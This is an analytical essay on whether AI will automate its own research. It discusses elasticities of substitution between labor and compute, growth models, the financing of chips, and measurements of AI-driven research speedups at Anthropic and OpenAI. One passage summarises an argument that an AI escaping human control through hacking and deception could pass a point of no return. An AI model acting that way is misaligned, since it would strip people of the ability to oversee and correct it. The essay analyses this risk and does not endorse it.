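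They also consider whether these figures understate the effect of research. If research caused all the growth that extra labor and capital don't explain, one percent more research would raise output by about 0.3 percent, which is still only half the effect of one percent more labor.

However, the 20 percent share is weak evidence about what a sudden surge in research would do. It reflects both how much a given increase in research effort contributes to growth and how fast that effort has increased, which has been slow compared with what automation could bring. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand, research could account for a much larger share of growth, even if each extra researcher were less useful than the last.

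The essay's numbers also imply that AI labor is more valuable in research while it is scarce, because increasing research labor by one percent takes far fewer workers than increasing all labor by one percent. Suppose AI first supplied as much labor as all of today's researchers, and suppose the essay's lower estimate for research, an elasticity of about 0.12, applied to research labor alone. Using the AI labor for research would double the research workforce and raise output by about 9 percent. Using it elsewhere would expand the much larger general workforce by 5 percent and raise output by about 3 percent. Ordinary work would become the better use only once AI supplied about 15 times as much labor as today's researchers do. This rough calculation leaves out laboratory equipment and the years that research can take to raise output. Still, it suggests that automating all ordinary work could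 be worth more in total even if the first AI workers were more valuable in research.

Erdil and Barnett partly answer this by arguing that firms capture only a small part of the benefit of their research and so have less reason to automate it. But that argument applies less to an AI company whose research directly improves the product it sells.

### Which work AI would take over first

Erdil and Barnett also argue that AI able to do all research would already be able to do most other jobs. Using O\*NET, a survey of what people do in different occupations, they judged that only 6 of the 14 tasks listed for medical scientists, and only one of the five most important, require abstract reasoning alone. The other four important tasks include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found that much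 of the work requires physical presence or complex use of computers. AI with these abilities could also do a wide range of routine jobs, so they expect waves of automation across the economy before AI fully takes over research.

This is convincing for medicine but less so for AI research, which involves no toxic materials or tissue samples. AI research does need long-term planning and coordination with other people, and AI with those skills could probably do much other office work. But a company can use a new ability before selling it, so the reasons Chan and colleagues give for AI companies to automate their own research early still apply.

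The first AI systems able to replace skilled staff may be expensive to run, which would make highly paid AI researchers an obvious group to replace early. Mistakes also matter less in research than in surgery, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. Research is less regulated than many other fields, and it may benefit more from greater intelligence than most jobs do.

Events since the essay appeared give these reasons some support. AI now writes most of the approved code at Anthropic. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Writing code is only part of research, and having AI write it doesn't necessarily raise productivity. But AI companies seem to have automated some of their own work well ahead of most other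 firms.

Erdil and Barnett later acquired a financial interest in their side of the dispute. In April 2025, they and Tamay Besiroglu announced Mechanize, which makes simulated workplaces and tests for training AI to do ordinary jobs. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) put the potential market at around $60 trillion a year, the total wages of the world's workers. The essay had advised AI companies that automating ordinary office tasks would be more profitable than building brilliant scientific reasoners. Erdil and Barnett may have founded the company because they believed this. The AI companies that predict automated research also have an interest in their own view.

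### Economic value and danger

None of this settles whether automated AI research is the most dangerous stage of AI development. Even if ordinary work accounts for nearly all of AI's economic value, a few thousand automated researchers inside one company could produce a system that people can't control.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues for separating the question of when AI will accelerate economic growth from the question of when it might bring about a point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to prevent a disaster. Both would result from advances in AI, but not necessarily the same ones. Automation might speed up growth through better vision, control of movement and understanding of instructions. An AI system that escaped human control might instead rely on hacking and deception,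 and could do so before robots had transformed a single industry. Kokotajlo therefore thinks the point of no return could come before growth accelerates.

The same applies to power between countries. Better cyberweapons or other military technology might add almost nothing to GDP and still change which country can coerce another. Competing governments might use AI for these purposes first, even if using it in shops and offices would make their citizens richer.

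### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues model how AI's research skill could grow faster than its economic usefulness. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which help produce goods and services. Only the narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while economic output does not.

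The outcome depends on how much each gain in efficiency adds to broad capabilities, and on whether that effect weakens as efficiency rises. Cunningham and colleagues measure the weakening with a superelasticity, the percentage change in the effect for each one percent rise in efficiency. Broad capabilities accelerate only if

combined strength of the research loops + superelasticity > 1

In the earlier example of acceleration, the loops had a combined strength of 1.1. If the superelasticity is −0.2, each doubling of efficiency reduces its effect on broad capabilities by about 13 percent. Adding −0.2 to 1.1 gives 0.9, so broad capabilities improve more and more slowly even though algorithms improve faster and faster.

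This could happen because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimization problems, while other work may require data that AI companies don't have. Cunningham and colleagues admit that dividing work this cleanly is a strong simplification. They think faster progress would plausibly extend to coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. A narrow system might also discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which could quickly improve broad capabilities.

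If AI took over the search for better algorithms while remaining poor at most jobs, this narrow acceleration would contradict the order that Erdil and Barnett expect. It could still be harmful, because AI might get better at hacking as it gets better at coding. Success at hacking, like success at coding, is fairly easy to check, since an attack either gains access or fails.

### Revenue, chips and data

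A company whose AI is useful only for research would have trouble paying for more chips, because the economic loop depends on revenue from broad capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues apply this loop both to the whole economy, where output means GDP, and to a single AI company, where it means revenue. A single company can grow very quickly without visibly changing GDP, partly because it can buy chips that others would have used. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI, so there are many such chips to buy. The world as a whole, however, can get more chips only by producing them.

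The opening section's example of a fading research loop shows how much difference this can make. There the direct elasticity was 0.5 and the core loop had a strength of 0.4. To add the economic loops, Cunningham and colleagues divide the core loop's strength by one minus the direct elasticity:

0.4 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8

This is still below the threshold of 1. Now suppose, again with invented values, that one percent more capability brings in 0.3 percent more revenue, and that spending on every kind of compute grows in proportion to revenue. If one percent more training compute raises capability by 0.5 percent, the loop through training compute adds

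0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

The company also buys compute for experiments and for AI researchers. If one percent more of this research compute speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.4 percent, it adds

(0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.12

The total is 1.07, so progress accelerates. More revenue would also pay for more data, which the example leaves out.

Nobody has measured these links well. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but investors still provide most of the money the companies spend. The effect on the wider economy is much harder to see, and the executives in the survey expected AI to raise their firms' output by only 0.8 percent over the next three years. The loop within AI companies is clearly operating, but the evidence for a strong loop through GDP is so far mostly theoretical.

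### The GATE model

*GATE* (2025) describes the most detailed model of the economy-wide loop, Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. One part of the model converts investment into effective compute. Another estimates what share of human tasks this compute can automate. A third calculates the effect on output and consumption and how much the economy then invests in further AI.

Growth accelerates mainly because an economy can invest in more AI workers but can't quickly produce more people. Epoch AI reports growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent a year while automation is under way, or about 6 to 60 percent. These gains arrive over roughly a decade and occur even though the model includes weak links between tasks. Epoch AI says its researchers had expected explosive growth but were surprised by how quickly it arrived and how hard it was to make it disappear.

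Epoch AI warns that these results depend on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch AI's own forecasts. The model leaves out advances in technology other than AI, regulation, and the chance that people lose control of AI. It is unreliable near full automation because it treats training mainly as a way to automate more human tasks, so training compute falls to zero once none are left. The model is also complicated, with over forty parameters by Epoch AI's count, and Epoch AI says that some optional features can make the simulation unstable.

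GATE's most important assumption for this dispute is that increases in effective compute automate a growing share of work across the economy. The model can therefore show how powerful the economic loop could be if broad capabilities kept up with narrow ones, but not whether they would.

### Running out of GDP

The economic loop can also fail for lack of money. If spending on compute keeps growing much faster than the economy, it eventually takes up an impossible share of output. Cunningham and colleagues call this the possibility that "we 'run out of GDP'" and attribute it to forthcoming work by their co-author Basil Halperin. The concern predates the current boom. Fortune (2024) reported a warning by Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the hardware for one training run could theoretically cost more than US GDP by around the mid-2030s.

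Judging by current figures, total spending could reach that level much sooner. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. For the world's AI compute to keep growing about 3.3-fold a year while the price-performance of chips improves 1.35-fold, spending would have to rise about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $6 trillion after two years and exceed the current GDP of the United States, about $30 trillion, in less than four. If the American economy grew by 20 percent a year, spending would overtake it only about a year later. If spending only doubled each year, it would reach $30 trillion after about five years.

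No economy could spend all its output on chips, so compute growth will have to slow unless chips become cheaper much faster or AI brings about truly explosive economic growth. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what a slowdown would do to AI progress. They measure that progress by METR's time horizon. In their model,

growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + r) × growth of research and training compute

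where ε is the percentage increase in the time horizon from one percent more training compute, and r is again the returns to research effort. They estimate ε at about 0.45. Since ε and r stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

To test whether ε is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose almost linearly with compute over about four orders of magnitude, flattening somewhat at the top. They then applied the model to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, AI that can do a month-long task with 50 percent reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years.

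These forecasts aren't evidence against a software-only explosion, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that one can't happen. In their main model, algorithms improve only through experimental compute, so extra AI researchers make no difference. The model also starts from a steady seven-month doubling of the time horizon, much slower than the 131-day doubling since 2023. If the model is right, the growth rate of compute should also have risen by about 60 percent. If it hasn't, something else has sped up progress, possibly better algorithms or AI's help with research.

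### Borrowing against future revenue

For now, AI companies can buy far more chips than their revenue would pay for. Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion of debt to the project. About $34.5 billion of it pays for chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic. Broadcom, which benefits when Anthropic uses more of these chips, has agreed to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders demanded 8.5 percent interest on the other $4.5 billion, which lacks that protection, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt.

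Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. That seems right for the next year or two, but much larger sums would be harder to raise. Broadcom and its financial partners want to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing systems through 2028, about twenty times the size of this first deal. At a similar price, the chips alone would cost up to roughly $700 billion, and Broadcom could hardly guarantee most of that on the same terms. The Information describes capital as already the main bottleneck and reports that data centers could require nearly $7 trillion of investment by 2030.

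The time needed to plan and build compute may also limit how fast companies can spend. Epoch AI assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds a year to that time. On that assumption, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive in about 2035 instead of 2030.

Lenders are willing to wait because they expect revenue to keep growing. Annualized revenue had passed $25 billion at OpenAI by February 2026 and $47 billion at Anthropic by May. But serving more customers takes more computing power. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes how AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how much they will need, and risk either paying for idle chips or turning customers away. Chips that are serving customers also can't be used for research.

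Broad automation could eventually bring in far more revenue. Epoch AI estimates that people who could work remotely earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide, almost 280 times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic on those dates. If their revenue tripled every year, the two companies would need about five years to reach that amount. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the present pace of scaling beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. A company that had automated its own research but little else would struggle to meet that condition, and might have to attempt an intelligence explosion with roughly the chips it already had.

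## Evidence on whether research labor can replace compute

How much automated research could speed up progress with a fixed supply of chips depends largely on the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. Erdil and Barnett borrowed a figure from manufacturing because they had no good estimate for AI research. Whitfill and Wu made a first attempt to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' behavior and got two opposite answers.

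### Four companies and two answers

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each of the 27 observations is for one company in one year, and most come from DeepMind and OpenAI.

Whitfill and Wu assume that each company does its research at the lowest possible cost. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, such a company uses more compute per employee, and the size of the increase reveals how easily compute and labor can replace each other:

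ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

Here K is research compute, L is the number of employees, w is the average wage, p is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 1, the company uses ten times as much compute per employee, and compute's share of the budget stays the same. If σ is 0.5, it uses about three times as much, and compute's share falls. If σ is 2, it uses a hundred times as much, and compute's share rises.

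In the first version of the model, compute itself is the input researchers need. The estimate of σ is then 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

In the second version, the input is near-frontier experiments. As in Davidson's formula, their number depends on research compute divided by training compute. Researchers' ability to learn from smaller experiments doesn't affect the estimate unless it improves over time. This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

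If σ is above 1, a fully automated research loop with a fixed supply of chips accelerates whenever r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If σ is below 1, the loop accelerates in Whitfill and Wu's model only if progress would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers, a condition they find fairly implausible.

The same spending pattern can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, the largest training runs grow a hundredfold, and a company spends a growing share of its budget on compute. If the input is compute, the company is spending a larger share on something that got cheaper, as it would if compute could replace labor. If the input is near-frontier experiments, the company is spending a larger share on them even though each now costs ten times more relative to wages, which suggests that labor can't replace them. The dispute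 depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. They note that accounting for training compute changed the estimate completely, which should not have happened if the first version were right. But the data for the first version are better.

### How far to trust the estimates

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data and methods. The table gives each estimate of σ, with its standard error in brackets.

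| Analysis | Compute as the input | Near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

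They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but the first version's results are less robust than that suggests. Its estimate of σ falls slightly below 1 when compute prices are calculated differently, and its estimate using data from 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out a value below 1. The second version's estimates are more consistent, always near or below zero, but they rely more heavily on the weakest part of the data.

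Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that a company could always run the same number of near-frontier experiments. The estimate then depends entirely on how staff numbers changed with prices and training compute. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

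The staff numbers also include people who don't do research, and many of the wages are estimates from job postings and salary websites. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for errors in the data, the standard errors of the main estimates rose to 0.66 and 0.42. The standard errors are themselves uncertain because the data cover only four companies.

One commenter on an earlier version calculated that the method put OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, although the company had spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied that if the estimates were off by a constant proportion, only the constant term would change, not σ. That is correct, but nobody knows whether the proportion was constant. Another commenter guessed that extra researchers would help Anthropic more than extra chips, although it spends more on chips. If so, companies aren't choosing the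 cheapest mix, and the method doesn't work.

Like the manufacturing estimates, these data reflect the effect of adding people, not of making them smarter or faster. Companies have never been able to buy much extra speed or judgment, so historical data can't show whether superhuman researchers would make up for a shortage of compute.

### Improvements that grow with scale

By one estimate, better algorithms made the main stage of language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which improvements were responsible.

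The researchers began with small models, removing or replacing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Multiplying the separate gains together gave a 21.7-fold improvement, but testing all the improvements at once gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raised the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

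They then tested whether the gains grow with compute by training transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of language model, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If this trend continued, switching from LSTMs to early transformers would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 352 at 2023 compute levels.

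A second improvement also grew with scale. Developers must divide training compute between making a model larger and giving it more data. A rule published in 2020 put too much into size, and correcting it in 2022 gave another 3.7-fold gain at 2023 compute levels. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes together account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. They think algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold at small scale, less than chips typically improve in a decade.

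The study's weak point is its extrapolation from small models. The largest models tested had 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues extended the LSTM results by about five orders of magnitude, which Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calls heroic. LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have spent on transformers. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two trends 25 percent larger or smaller, so the general finding is more secure than the exact factors. But the study ends in 2023 and leaves out later methods such as reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach models to work through problems step by step.

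The finding supports the view that experiments have to be large, because an algorithm that excels at the frontier may look ordinary in a small test. Ho reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Ho adds that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time.

But the transformer was already several times more efficient than the LSTM in small tests, so researchers didn't need a frontier experiment to notice it. Gundlach and colleagues used only small models to infer how the advantage would grow with scale. If their method is reliable, AI researchers could use it to look for other algorithms that improve with scale. If it isn't, the factor of 352 is in doubt. Small tests can mislead, and the 2020 rule was wrong partly because it relied on experiments with models that were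 too small.

### When better algorithms stop helping

Models of an intelligence explosion usually assume that capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute:

C = A × T

If training compute, T, stays fixed, doubling A still doubles C. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues compare this with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Suppose T is 100 and A is 50, so C is 5,000. Doubling A to 100 doubles C to 10,000. Doubling A again, to 200, has no effect, because there isn't enough training compute to make use of the better algorithms. If T also rises to 200, C rises to 40,000. With a fixed supply of chips, research labor can't raise capability above T², or 10,000 in this example, however many researchers there are and however good they are.

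This limit differs from a shortage of experiments. A company could have enough compute to test every idea and still gain nothing, because the best ideas only work in training runs larger than any it can carry out.

Cunningham and colleagues think the findings of Gundlach and colleagues conclusively rule out the simple formula. The tests show directly that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, at least in small models, but not that future algorithms will be useless without more compute. The simple formula and the second formula are the two ends of a range, and nobody proposes the second as an accurate description of AI.

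Cunningham and colleagues offer another reading of the evidence. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because compute was growing and companies wanted to use it. With little compute, they would have had little reason to look for such algorithms and no way to check them. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of what they have, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips could do the same, so an explosion might still be possible.

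These readings are hard to tell apart because researchers have rarely had to improve frontier AI without growing compute. The second reading explains why small-scale progress was slow without assuming it has to be, but it doesn't show that many good small-scale algorithms exist. Academic researchers have had a strong reason to look for such algorithms for years, although there are far fewer academics than the 20 million automated researchers that Chan and colleagues imagine.

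Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that growing compute may make new kinds of improvement possible. If so, an intelligence explosion that began after companies had built much larger computing systems could produce many algorithms that would be useless today. The timing of automation would then matter, because a later start would mean more compute.

### What this does to estimates of r

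Researchers usually calculate algorithmic efficiency indirectly, as the improvement in capability that growth in compute doesn't explain. If some algorithms work better at larger scale, some of the gains this method attributes to researchers came from buying more chips.

Suppose researchers discover an algorithm whose advantage over the old one grows in proportion to training compute. For the next five years they discover nothing, while training compute grows fourfold a year. Efficiency measured against the old algorithm also grows fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold in total. If the number of researchers doubled each year, efficiency would seem to double twice for every doubling of research effort, and r would appear to be 2 even though the research done in those five years contributed nothing.

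Gundlach and colleagues give a more realistic example, a series of modern transformers that all have the same design but are trained with more and more compute. The models seem to become 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold.

The possible error is large enough to matter. Using figures from the first version of the Gundlach study, Forethought finds that efficiency doubled about every 7 months when compute grew as it actually did, but only about every 13 months at a fixed, fairly small amount of compute. If the slower rate is the right one to use, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of r for language models falls from 1.9 to about 1.0, which is the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite yearly efficiency gains of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, and using those rates instead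 lowers the estimate to about 0.8.

This correction may go too far. An explosion on fixed chips would start with today's large systems, and at that scale the transformer is far better than what came before it. The rate of progress in small models could therefore understate what research can achieve in large ones. But we can't tell from the historical record how often researchers would have made such discoveries if compute had not been growing.

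Earlier work assumed that software was improving threefold a year. Ho now thinks the rate has been about tenfold, though he would not be surprised by anything from twofold to fiftyfold. Tenfold growth involves about twice as many doublings as threefold growth, so it would roughly double r and cancel the correction for scale.

Ho's higher figure includes better training data, which may explain much of the progress that people attribute to algorithms. He points out that capabilities improved over the year before his February 2026 article without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms. If data does explain much of the progress, the case for a compute limit would be weaker, since AI systems might be able to produce better data and training tasks on the chips they have. But better data could also be more useful at larger scale.

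After weighing this evidence, Ho considers a software-only explosion less likely than he did before, but he still gives about a 15 percent chance of a hundred-thousandfold improvement in software within a year. This is within Davidson's range of 10 to 40 percent for a similar event, even though Ho expects compute to be a strong limit and Davidson is one of the main critics of the compute argument.

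### How companies divide their compute

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to something other than final training runs. They report similar proportions for the Chinese companies that Denain and Wu studied and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. Even if AI companies used most of their research compute for experiments, that would not necessarily prove that experiments limit progress.

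These figures show that companies value exploratory work highly. A company that could choose the right algorithms without running experiments would have little reason to use nine times as much compute on other work as on its final runs. But the 90 percent also includes compute for synthetic data and unreleased models, so not all of it went to testing ideas.

The share also doesn't measure the size of each experiment. Suppose a final run uses 10 units of compute and experiments use 90. The company could run 90 experiments at a tenth of the final run's size or 9,000 at a thousandth. If it needs the 90 large ones, its experiments will need more compute as its models grow. If it learns just as much from the 9,000 small ones, it has much more room to improve with a fixed number of chips.

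Researchers also can't tell from one year's spending how easily labor could replace compute. Compute's share of that spending reflects the current mix of inputs, but it doesn't indicate how quickly the benefit of extra labor would shrink if labor grew a thousandfold. Researchers would need to see how the shares change as prices change, and few companies publish enough data for that. Even for Anthropic, Epoch AI could not separate staff costs from other expenses.

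The OpenAI estimate also casts doubt on Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research compute is one-third of training compute. If final runs took about 10 percent of the total, everything else took about nine times as much as those runs. The two ratios may define training differently, since the spending that The Information reported as training could include many experiments. A constant error in the ratio would not bias Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58. But if training runs have grown faster than research compute, as Davidson suspects, compute per employee has grown more slowly than they assumed, and the estimate is too high.

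How a company splits its compute between running AI researchers and running experiments is a newer measure that may become more informative. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that runs AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. That suggests AI labor has become much more valuable to the company, but OpenAI didn't report the share itself, which could have risen from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.5 to 50 percent.

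### Tests that would separate labor from compute

The best way to avoid these problems is to assign labor and compute at random instead of relying on the mix that companies choose. Ho and Whitfill propose doing this for compute by giving researchers randomly chosen budgets. They also want controlled experiments on how much software progress comes from better data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of both labor and compute, which would show whether extra labor helps less when compute is scarce.

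Such an experiment would need large differences between teams. Suppose labor and compute matter equally at the start, and researchers don't duplicate each other's work. Doubling labor alone would speed up progress by a factor of 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and 1.46 if σ is 2, a difference that would be hard to detect in a noisy experiment. Increasing labor tenfold would speed it up by a factor of 1.8 if σ is 0.5 and 4.3 if σ is 2.

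Giving many teams ten times the staff would be extremely expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI systems in place of some of the people. The results would apply most directly to automated research, but they would also depend on how good the AI systems were. Extra copies of a system with poor judgment might add little, even if better researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

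The cheapest proposal is to survey research managers on how much faster they would make progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The inputs are complements if the speedup from doubling both is larger than the product of the two separate speedups. For example, if a manager expects a factor of 1.3 from each change alone and 2 from both, the product is only 1.69, which points to complements. Managers know their own bottlenecks well, but they have no experience of a thousandfold increase in labor, and small errors in their guesses could reverse the result.

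In their September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues were still asking AI companies for the randomized experiment. The closest result they report is a July METR study in which AI agents tried to speed up NanoGPT training. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 for each one percent of extra speed.

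The agents' curve comes from a single run, and their spending covered both their thinking and their experiments. More money bought more of each, so a shortage of experiments probably wasn't what stopped them. They seem to have run out of good ideas, which is a limit on the quality of AI labor. To learn whether labor can replace compute, METR would have to hold the budget for experiments constant and increase only the budget for thinking.

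## Evidence on how strong the loop is now

Speeding up NanoGPT is only a small part of AI research, and Cunningham and colleagues also make a rough estimate for the whole field. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They work out how much each extra point would have to boost research for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

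### Fifteen percent per point

In their calculation, the strength of the loop, S, is the product of three numbers:

S = r × u × 6.5

Here r is the returns to research effort, and u is the proportional rise in research effort from using a model one ECI point better. The 6.5 is the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7. Cunningham and colleagues take it from the historical relationship between scores and training compute, assuming that better algorithms help as much as an equal increase in compute. They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. Progress sustains its own acceleration when S exceeds 1, so with r at 1, u has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

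Raising the score by one point takes about 15 percent more efficiency, which takes about 15 percent more research effort when r is 1. If the improved model adds at least that much effort, the next point requires no more people or chips. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the company would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

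Nobody has measured u. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers more productive. One influential trial that year found that AI slowed programmers down. By April 2026, Anthropic staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. That makes S about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

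### How easily the verdict changes

Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates of yearly algorithmic progress, threefold and Ho's later tenfold, but use only the lower. With the tenfold estimate, r becomes ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1, and the threshold for u falls to 1/(2.1 × 6.5), or about 7 percent. The same 9 percent is then enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

The loop may still be below the threshold, because research inputs have probably grown faster too. The calculation leaves out growth in the compute that runs AI researchers, even though OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running coding systems rose a hundredfold. If total research inputs are growing more than about 3.7-fold a year, 9 percent per point is too little to reach the threshold, even with tenfold algorithmic progress.

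The 9 percent is also probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate very likely overstates the gain, and cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. It criticized the survey's sample size and framing, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

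Even if each engineer truly became four times as productive, research effort would rise by less than fourfold, because research also needs chips. If labor has a third of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill assume, effort rises by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That works out to 3 percent per point, well below both thresholds.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If AI had produced the whole fourfold gain over the last eight points, the current figure would be 19 percent per point, above both thresholds before any correction for chips. Cunningham and colleagues think u is probably rising.

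Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating u from spending. Older studies imply that a model one point better is worth about 15 to 30 percent more inference compute. Multiplying this percentage by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers gives u. If the share were 10 percent, u would be 1.5 to 3 percent. The share would have to be at least half for u to reach 15 percent, or about a quarter for u to reach 7 percent. They found no data on this share, though they think it is still low.

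### What the companies count

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes this as work that Claude does from end to end while people supervise. The ratings may be inaccurate because Anthropic used its own models to make them.

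Even an accurate share would not show how much faster research was going. Under Benjamin Jones's weak-link formula with an elasticity of 0.5, making 26 percent of research free would multiply research effort by roughly 1.35, or by 1.8 if the company could move all the savings to the remaining tasks. But a quarter of the work may not account for a quarter of the cost, and Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead.

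Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring once AI enables it to make two years of progress in one. Its August risk report estimated the speedup at less than twofold. According to 80,000 Hours, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, and Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's hundredfold figure measures the company's inputs to AI research, not its output. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards a model that can advance AI research by March 2028. This target provides little evidence about how strong the loop is today.

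The newest staff estimates are much higher than fourfold. The Indian Express also reports that Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model estimate they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken at face value, that doubling would be a gain of more than 15 percent per point if the two models were less than about 4.5 points apart. METR considers these estimates very weak evidence because they come from informal polls and measure individual productivity rather than the whole company's. If employees really were 12 times as productive while the company's models improved only twice as fast, something other than labor would have to be limiting progress.

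### Two years of progress in one

METR published more direct evidence on November 5, 2026, after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Its best guess is that Anthropic's models are now improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores, including those of unreleased models, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

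METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Forethought assumes that growing compute supplied half of earlier progress. If that is right, and compute's contribution did not speed up, the pace of software progress must have tripled for the overall pace to double. METR attributes about 80 percent of the speedup to AI, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence for this from the public version.

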